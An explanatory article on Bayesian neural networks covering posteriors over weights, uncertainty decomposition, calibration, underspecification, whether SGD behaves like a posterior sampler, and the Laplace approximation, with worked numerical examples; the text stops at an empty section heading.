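# Bayesian neural networks, and whether a trained network is one model or many

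## What a Bayesian treatment of a neural network is

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Its prediction is an average over many possible sets of weights, and the spread among those sets measures how much the training data leave undetermined. Gal (2016), in the thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*, traces the idea to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where John Denker and colleagues put a probability distribution over weights in 1987 and Tishby, Levin and Solla set out the statistical framework in 1989. David MacKay and Radford Neal turned the idea into working methods in the first half of the 1990s.

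Engineers ordinarily train a network, store one list of weights and use that. Bayesian methods treat the stored list as one candidate among many that fit the data about equally well. Other researchers hold that a single large network already contains many models, or that many different lists are the same model. These positions are partly about different things, and it takes a little mathematics to see where they conflict.

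### From one weight setting to a distribution

A neural network is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and a list of numbers w, called the weights, and outputs a prediction f(x; w). A weight setting is a choice of values for all the weights. When the task is to pick a class, a final step called the softmax turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one.

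Training is a search for one good weight setting. It starts from random numbers and changes them little by little to lower the loss, a number for how badly the predictions fit the training data D, which consist of inputs x₁ to xₙ with known outputs y₁ to yₙ. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct outputs. A low loss therefore means a high value of

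p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w),

which is the likelihood of w. When the output is a quantity such as a price, the common assumption is that the true values scatter around f(x; w) with Gaussian noise, and the negative log likelihood then comes out as the familiar squared error, up to scale.

The Bayesian treatment adds a prior p(w), the probability of each weight setting before the data are in. Bayes' rule combines the two:

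p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

The left-hand side is the posterior. It is high for weight settings that fit the data and that the prior did not already rule out as implausible. The denominator p(D), known as the evidence, makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the output for a new input x, one then uses every weight setting at once, each with its posterior probability as its weight in the average:

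p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the Bayesian model average. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, describes it as an infinite ensemble with one model for each choice of weights. The formula is uncontroversial because it follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

As a toy example, suppose that only two weight settings exist, A and B, and that each has a prior probability of 1/2. A gives the training labels a probability of 0.02 and B gives them 0.01, so the posterior is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. On a new photograph, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. The Bayesian model average is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Ordinary training would keep only A, which fits the training labels better, and give 0.9.

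Nobody can write down the posterior for a real network, because the integral in the denominator has no closed form. Researchers instead draw a finite number of weight settings from an approximation to the posterior and average their predictions; the benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes ordinary training as an approximation that puts all the probability on a single weight setting. If the true posterior has one sharp peak, this gives almost the same predictions as averaging over the full posterior.

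### Weight decay as a prior

Most people who train networks already use something that looks like a prior. Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and so keeps the weights small. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a strong default. To see the connection, take logarithms in Bayes' rule:

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + constant.

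Now let the prior give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s². Then −log p(w) equals ‖w‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, and the right-hand side becomes the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖² with λ = 1/(2s²), so stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower prior. The weights that minimise the loss with weight decay are therefore the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ). *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives the result in this form. Papers that write the penalty as half of λ‖w‖² get a variance of 1/λ.

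For example, *probly* sets the prior's standard deviation to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The variance is therefore 0.25, so λ is 2 when the loss is a sum over the 50,000 training images, or 0.00004 when it is a mean.

The match applies only to the peak of the posterior. Wilson says that finding this peak is "not at all Bayesian", since it still relies on a single weight setting. A completely flat prior, for example, does not affect the search for the peak, but it can have a large effect on the average over weight settings.

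A Gaussian prior on millions of weights carries assumptions about the function a network computes, and these depend on the architecture, the network's layout of units and connections. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give the example of f(x) = w₀ + w₁x with a Gaussian prior on both weights. Every draw from that prior is a straight line, so the model cannot learn a curve however much data it is given. The same vague Gaussian on the weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, gives a very different distribution over functions, much better suited to images. Wilson treats the prior over weights as only a means of getting a prior over functions, which is the one that matters to him.

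### Four things called "a model"

The phrase "Bayesian model average" leaves open what a model is. Researchers use the word for at least four things.

The word "model" can mean an architecture. MacKay uses it roughly this way in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, but he also counts the noise assumption and the prior as part of the model, so two networks with the same layout and different priors are different models. He wants to settle questions such as how many hidden units (those between input and output) a network should have, and he does this by comparing the evidence p(D) of the candidate models.

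In the Bayesian model average, a model is a weight setting. Wilson calls the same thing a hypothesis.

A third use is for the function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that a weight setting computes. Different weight settings can compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but leaves every output the same. With ten distinct hidden units there are 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings. If the units use the common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the output unchanged. RBC Borealis points out that the Gaussian prior depends only on the size of the weights, so it generally gives the original and rescaled weights different probabilities even though they compute the same function.

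Finally, people use "model" to mean whatever solves a particular task, as in a translation model or a spam model. In this sense, a chatbot that translates, writes code and adds numbers does the work of many models.

So the answer to "one or many?" depends on whether we count architectures, weight settings, functions or tasks. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same design but are trained separately from different random starts. An ensemble of five networks has one architecture, five weight settings and, in practice, five functions, all for one task. The chatbot has one architecture, one weight setting and one function, for any number of tasks. Swapping two hidden units in a copy of a network gives a second weight setting but the same function, so averaging the predictions of the original and the copy gains nothing.

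### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network may give "cat" a probability of 0.5 because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, or because the training data contained few animals of that sort. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains no matter how much one learns from the same inputs. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. In the Bayesian treatment, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right.

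The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one takes as given. Someone who forecasts rain from yesterday's temperature alone will still be uncertain after ten thousand days of records, and in that set-up the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a barometer would remove some of it. Gruber and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

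To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers mostly use entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A prediction that is certain has entropy 0; an even split between two classes has entropy log 2 = 0.693, the most that two classes allow. For M networks, or M draws from a posterior, with predictions p₁ to p_M on the same input and average p̄, the following identity holds:

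H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the members, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. The mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. Later work credits *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) with formalising this split for Bayesian networks.

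Here is how it works out for two networks and two classes, with each network's probability for the first class:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the top row each network gives one class a probability of 0.9, with entropy −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, but the two networks favour opposite classes, which accounts for the other 0.368 nats. In the second row both networks give each class a probability of 0.5. Someone who sees only the averaged 0.5 cannot tell these rows apart. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, show why the difference matters with the example of choosing which inputs to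 pay a human to label. Choosing by total entropy spends part of the budget on inherently noisy inputs, whose labels teach the network little.

A single network always scores zero on disagreement, because with M = 1 the mean member entropy equals the total entropy. The score is zero even on inputs the network has learned nothing about, so it is not evidence of learning. A single network can still estimate noise, and for numerical outputs it commonly does this by predicting a variance alongside its best guess.

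Total uncertainty can also be measured by variance instead of entropy. The total variance is the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. With the first class coded as 1 and the second as 0, the top row of the table gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so disagreement makes up 64% of the total, compared with 53% by entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the choice of measure should depend on the decision at hand, with variance used for squared-error losses and entropy for logarithmic losses. They also warn that either term of the entropy split can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove or leave in place.

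### Calibration and distribution shift

None of this guarantees that the probabilities are reliable. The standard check is calibration, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines as the condition that, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

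The expected calibration error measures calibration with finite data. To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8, and makes 40 at 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. On a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that a small network from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. That result prompted much of the later work. However, Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction.

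Calibration differs from both accuracy and disagreement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. One can compute the disagreement between networks on a single input without knowing the right answer, whereas measuring calibration requires many inputs and their outcomes. Five networks that confidently make the same mistakes don't disagree, but they are very badly calibrated.

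Calibration is always relative to some population of inputs, so a network can lose it under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those it was trained on. If a network is trained on scans from one hospital, a good calibration score there doesn't guarantee good calibration at another hospital with different machines. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which proposed deep ensembles for estimating uncertainty, tested behaviour under shift by giving networks examples from classes absent from their training data, where the right response is high uncertainty. The hope behind a Bayesian treatment is that weight settings which give the same predictions on familiar inputs will give different ones on unfamiliar inputs, since the training data constrain the function less there. But Lakshminarayanan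 and colleagues caution that even an exact Bayesian model average may not be robust to shift if the model's assumptions are wrong.

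## The view that a trained network is one hypothesis among many

On the Bayesian view, a trained network is one hypothesis among many about how inputs relate to outputs, and anyone who uses it alone relies entirely on that hypothesis even though the data did not determine which one is correct.

### The case for averaging

Wilson and Izmailov would fit the number of airline passengers from 1949 to 1960 with a polynomial of degree 10,000 rather than a straight line or a cubic. The line and the cubic are special cases of the large polynomial, and some setting of its coefficients surely describes reality better than either. Our beliefs about what drives air travel also shouldn't depend on how many data points we have. Most people would still choose the line or the cubic because they fear overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. Using the large polynomial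 requires a sensible prior over the coefficients, one that makes wild curves possible but improbable.

They therefore separate two properties of a model. Its support is the range of data sets it could produce, and its inductive biases are the relative probabilities it gives those data sets before training. A convolutional network has very wide support, since it can fit even photographs with random labels. But its prior gives much more probability to labels that follow the structure of the images. On this account, the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a network will do on new inputs.

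Wilson and Izmailov trace their view to MacKay and Neal, who both favoured flexible models in the 1990s. MacKay pointed out that Bayes' rule has an Occam's razor built into it. The evidence p(D) must add up to one over all possible data sets, so a model that could explain any data set gives little probability to each one. If one model spreads its probability evenly over four data sets, another spreads it evenly over a thousand, and both cover the actual data, the evidence favours the first by 250 to 1 without an added penalty for complexity. Neal showed that as the number of hidden units in a network with random weights goes to infinity, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Even an infinitely large network can therefore make sensible predictions, provided one averages over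 its possible weights.

Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to today's large models in a position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They think the field has pursued accuracy on large image and text datasets and neglected uncertainty.

Wilson argues that averaging matters most when many weight settings fit the data well but make different predictions. Researchers can test whether this is true of real networks.

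### Equally good networks that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is an epidemic, in which cases at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But under the standard epidemic equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% for the first pair and below 5% for the second.

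To look for the same thing in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, by continuing its training on ImageNet with different seeds and different starting values for the newly added weights. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artificially damaged ones, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

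| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 networks are practically indistinguishable on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones a network one standard deviation above the mean gets 22% right and a network one below gets 17%. Picking the network with the best ImageNet score doesn't help, since D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between that score and accuracy on the damaged images.

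Two networks with the same accuracy can also differ in which images they get wrong. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ImageNet photographs. For the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, they disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Part of that rise follows from their lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since two networks that are wrong about three-quarters of the time have many more ways to differ. Pairs of BiT networks, which were trained on more data, disagreed on only 9% and 25% of the same two sets, so the extra data narrowed the range of functions that training could produce but still left more than one.

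Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random seed for the last training stage. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth type. Someone with only one of these networks could not have known that its calibration on the fifth type depended on the seed.

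This is good evidence for the premise of the Bayesian argument, but D'Amour and colleagues draw a different practical conclusion from it. They ask developers to test directly for the behaviour they need, and researchers to find ways to steer training towards predictors that have it. Averaging the candidates would not replace either of these, because some failures are common to all of them. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks predict the diagnosis in data like that, so using them helps any network fit the data. An average over networks that fit well would therefore use the marks too, and the networks would disagree too little to warn anyone of the problem.

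### Averaging and combining

Minka (2002) explains in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that Bayesian model averaging is "soft model selection" and doesn't work like a committee, whose members make up for each other's weaknesses. The formula assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and we average only because we don't yet know which one. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis.

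Suppose that half of all photographs show daytime scenes and half show night scenes, and that two models have equal prior probability. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 by day and 0.4 by night, and model B does the reverse. With two possible labels, each model is right on half the photographs. The plain average of their predictions gives the correct label a probability of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 on every photograph, so the average is always right.

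Now suppose the training data consist of 55 day photographs and 45 night ones. Each day photograph multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each night photograph divides them by the same number. There are ten more day photographs than night ones, so the final odds are 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The Bayesian model average is now almost identical to model A, and it is wrong on every night photograph. More data will not fix this. Among 10,000 photographs drawn at random, one kind typically outnumbers the other by about 100, which makes the odds about 10³⁵ to 1 in favour of one model, even though neither is better than the other.

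In Minka's example, the hypotheses are three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. The Bayesian average does worse as the training set grows, because it gives more and more weight to the one circle that fits slightly better. He notes that it would favour that circle even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

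His remedy is to keep using Bayesian inference but change the hypotheses. If the mixture of models is itself a hypothesis, Bayes' rule can assign a high probability to it. In the day-and-night example, the equal mixture gives the 100 training labels a probability 52 times as high as model A does, so a posterior that included the mixture would already put more weight on it than on model A.

Wilson accepts the distinction but thinks it does little to weaken the case for Bayesian neural networks. A large network can represent a very wide range of functions, including one that behaves like A by day and like B by night, and that function is a single hypothesis. If the hypotheses include something close to the truth, we want the posterior to settle on it. He adds that a deep ensemble should collapse onto one hypothesis in the same way, because each member is a separate attempt to find one good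 weight setting. In this respect, it is more like the Bayesian average than like ensemble methods that add new hypotheses by combining old ones. The reply is convincing for networks flexible enough to represent the right combination, but not for networks that are too small or have the wrong architecture, because combining several of those could represent something that none of them can represent alone.

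### Training as a draw from the posterior

Another interpretation is that ordinary training already behaves roughly like a random draw from the posterior, rather than a search for one good hypothesis that ignores the rest. In the toy example of two weight settings with posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, an optimiser always returns the first, while a sampler returns the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. If real training is close to sampling, then D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks are roughly 50 posterior samples, and averaging their predictions estimates the Bayesian model average.

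Theory gives some reason to expect this. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each change to the weights from a few randomly chosen training examples, making the path downhill noisy. In physics, a downhill path with the right amount of noise eventually visits every point with a frequency that depends on its height. If the loss is the height, those frequencies can be made to equal the posterior probabilities. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition for SGD to follow the same kind of equation as this physical process: the noise must be equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats SGD with a constant step size, which first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it, and shows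 how to tune the bouncing so that it approximates the posterior. The question still needs experiments, because in real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and nobody trains for long enough to be sure that the frequencies have settled.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They compared functions rather than weights, since no two training runs end at exactly the same weights. To make functions countable, they identified each one with the labels it gives to a fixed set of 100 test images in two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such labellings, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training set S perfectly.

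For each function f they estimated two numbers:

- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training ends at f. They trained up to a million networks from different random starts, stopped each one as soon as it classified all the training images correctly, and counted how often each labelling came up.
- P_B(f | S) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, given that it fits S. This is a Bayesian posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood, which is 1 for functions that fit the training set and 0 for all others.

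Mingard and colleagues estimated the second number using Neal's limit. They sampled from the Gaussian process to which very wide networks converge, because drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images perfectly would be infeasible.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units was trained on 10,000 images from the MNIST collection to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples by each method. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability in each case. Their probabilities under SGD and the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test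 images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. The match was also good for other architectures, several variants of SGD, and datasets of clothing images and film reviews.

These results are striking, but they are limited in two ways. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Two methods will therefore give similar probabilities to functions whenever they have similar error rates on each image, which is a less surprising kind of agreement. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show that training runs spread out like the posterior on pixelated photographs or images from new cameras, where we most want a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

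The match also weakens under some conditions. When Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, the functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The trained networks had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. With one common variant of SGD, increasing the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 also raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order but say they matter for getting the best performance.

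### Why training and sampling might agree

The proposed explanation is that functions occupy different volumes of weight space. In this set-up, a function's posterior probability is proportional to the share of weight space that computes it, while the probability that training finds it depends on how many starting points lead there. But if some functions occupy regions many orders of magnitude larger than others, most training runs will probably end in the large regions, whatever route they take. This would also explain the result with random labels, where the posterior was much less concentrated on its top functions and other influences could have a larger effect.

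Simple functions appear to have the large regions. A theorem from the theory of computation suggests why. When a fixed machine runs random instructions, it produces an output f with probability at most about 2 to the power −K(f), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest description of f. An output that takes 20 bits to describe can have a probability of up to about one in a million, while one that takes 100 bits is limited to about 10⁻³⁰. For a neural network, the random instructions are the weights and the output is the function. The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows a bias towards simplicity but doesn't prove one. Mingard and colleagues use an approximate version with constants that depend on the network.

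Mingard, Rees and colleagues pursue this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to the summary of their findings in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the probability of a function under random weights can fall roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also changed the networks so that small differences in the input led to chaotic differences in the output. This weakened the preference for simple functions, and the networks did worse on new inputs.

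With an all-or-nothing likelihood, this preference carries over unchanged to the posterior, because any two functions that fit the training data keep their prior odds. If one was a million times more probable than the other before training, it still is afterwards. The preference helps only when the true function is fairly simple, as it seems to be for handwritten digits, and would not help on data without any structure.

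### Networks found by guessing

If volume in weight space mostly explains why trained networks generalize, networks found without gradient descent should generalize too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and started again if it did not. A network that passes is a draw from the posterior with a uniform prior and an all-or-nothing likelihood. This method is too slow for any but tiny data sets. A classifier that guesses by coin toss needs about four billion attempts on average to get 32 labels right, so Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training examples from two classes, with a small image network called LeNet.

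That network has over 10,000 weights, and some weight settings fit every training example but misclassify all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks, however, did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up far more of weight space than bad ones, an idea they named the volume hypothesis. *Neural Redshift* (2024) instead suggests that the result depends on how weights translate into functions, since its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss but not with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

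However, Chiang and colleagues compared SGD-trained networks with guessed ones only when both had the same loss after their weights were rescaled. They acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem. Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce extreme scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right, and training practically stops there. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because it doesn't change which class gets the highest score. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks for each method. With the large starting weights, SGD reached an average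 test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guessing, while making them deeper hurt both about equally. They infer that the advantage of width comes from the optimiser and the effect of depth from the architecture.

The optimiser used in training therefore has biases of its own, and with 16 examples those biases cut the error from 17% to 4%. Pakman and colleagues tested whether 16 examples are too few for the volume effect to show, using up to 600 examples and all ten digits. Their networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. For this they used a method from statistical physics that walks at random through weight space and tends to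 avoid combinations it has already visited often. The runs took up to 645 hours. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for their basic network on MNIST. "Random" is the typical accuracy of a weight setting that fits all the training data, and full gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step.

| Training images | Random | SGD | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
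| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

The lead of SGD over random weights shrinks from 27 percentage points to 7. The lead also shrank in most of their other comparisons, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. How well the results support this conclusion depends partly on the measure. The lead of full gradient descent in the table falls from 30 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600, but random weights go from making 1.7 times as many errors to 2.2 times as many. By that ratio, the advantage of full gradient descent grew on MNIST for all three architectures tested, but shrank for all three on pictures of clothing. A network with two-valued weights trained on 600 examples is also very different from a modern network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*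 (2025), a theoretical study, describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

Mingard and colleagues also reply that the optimiser's bias helps explain why some networks do better than others, but not why all of them do far better than chance. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label their test images, more than half get between 47 and 53 wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Posterior samples and trained networks both come mostly from that tiny fraction, and the difference between two good methods is small by comparison. This seems right as an account of why large networks work at all. But for anyone who wants to use a trained network as a posterior sample, the difference between 83% and 96% accuracy is large, and an ensemble of trained networks averages over whatever distribution the optimiser produces, which may not be the posterior.

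That would not trouble Wilson much. He sees the aim as an accurate average, which requires weight settings that fit the data well and make different predictions. They don't have to be faithful samples from the posterior.

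## How the posterior over weights is approximated

Computing the posterior exactly requires the evidence p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the integral of the likelihood times the prior over all weights. This integral has an exact solution for a few simple models. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, for example, the exponent of the likelihood times the prior is quadratic in the weights, so the posterior is also Gaussian. A neural network's output is nonlinear in its weights, and the integral then has no known closed form.

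With a single weight, a computer can add up the values on a fine grid. But a grid with ten values per weight has ten billion points for ten weights, and a one followed by a million zeros for a million weights. Drawing weights from the prior and keeping those that fit is also impractical beyond a few dozen training examples, as Chiang and colleagues found. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, say that in practice one can evaluate only about 10 to 100 weight settings. The methods below are different ways of choosing those settings.

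The posterior of a neural network also has many separate peaks. Below, a "region" means a set of neighbouring weight settings around one peak, from which ordinary training would reach the same point.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on one peak. One first trains the network in the ordinary way with weight decay, which gives the peak ŵ. Close to ŵ, the negative log posterior is shaped like a bowl:

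−log p(w | D) ≈ constant + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at ŵ, which measures the curvature in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at ŵ is zero. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.

Along each principal direction of the bowl, the Gaussian has variance 1/(c + 1/s²), where c is the curvature from the data and s² is the variance of the prior. If a small change to the weights in that direction would spoil the fit, c is large and the Gaussian is narrow. If the change would barely affect the outputs, c is close to zero and the Gaussian is about as wide as the prior.

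### A worked example with one weight

Take a model that gives label 1 the probability σ(wx), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the logistic function. The training data are two points at x = 1 with label 1 and two at x = −1 with label 0, and the prior on w is a standard normal. Each point contributes a factor σ(w) to the likelihood, so the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

4 log(1 + e⁻ʷ) + w²/2.

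Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 4σ(−w), which holds at about w = 1.04. The second derivative there is 1 + 4σ(w)σ(−w) = 1 + 4 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 1.77, and the posterior variance is its inverse, 0.56.

At a new input x, the score wx has mean m = 1.04x and variance v = 0.56x². The average of σ over a Gaussian has no closed form either, but σ is close in shape to the cumulative Gaussian curve, for which the average does. This gives the probit approximation:

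average prediction ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

At x = 5, the input to the sigmoid has mean 5.2 and variance about 14, so √(1 + π · 14/8) is about 2.55 and the average prediction is σ(5.2/2.55) = σ(2.04) = 0.88. The single best weight gives σ(5.2) = 0.995.

| x | Best weight only | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 0.90 |
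| Very large | 1 | 0.90 |

The average levels off because the mean of the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to x. Far from the data, any positive w gives a probability of almost 1 and any negative w gives almost 0, so the average is the posterior probability that w is positive. That probability is 0.92 under the Laplace Gaussian, and summing the exact posterior on a grid gives 0.93, so the probit formula's 0.90 is slightly too low. The Laplace approximation works well here because the posterior has one peak and is nearly Gaussian.

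The Bayesian average is above 0.5 at x = 1,000, even though the data include no inputs that far away. Four consistent points are fair evidence that w is positive, and every curve in this model keeps rising or falling towards certainty. The average includes only hypotheses that the model contains, and no value of w represents the possibility that the pattern stops at x = 3.

Networks with ReLU units behave similarly. Far enough from the origin in any direction, such a network becomes a linear function of distance. Its scores therefore usually grow without limit, and a single network approaches certainty on inputs unlike anything in its training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved for two-class problems that a Gaussian posterior can keep confidence below a limit less than one, and that a Gaussian over the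 last layer alone is enough. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, last-layer Bayesian methods began with this result. "Fixes" overstates it, however, because the limit may still be as high as the 0.90 in the example.

### Laplace for large networks

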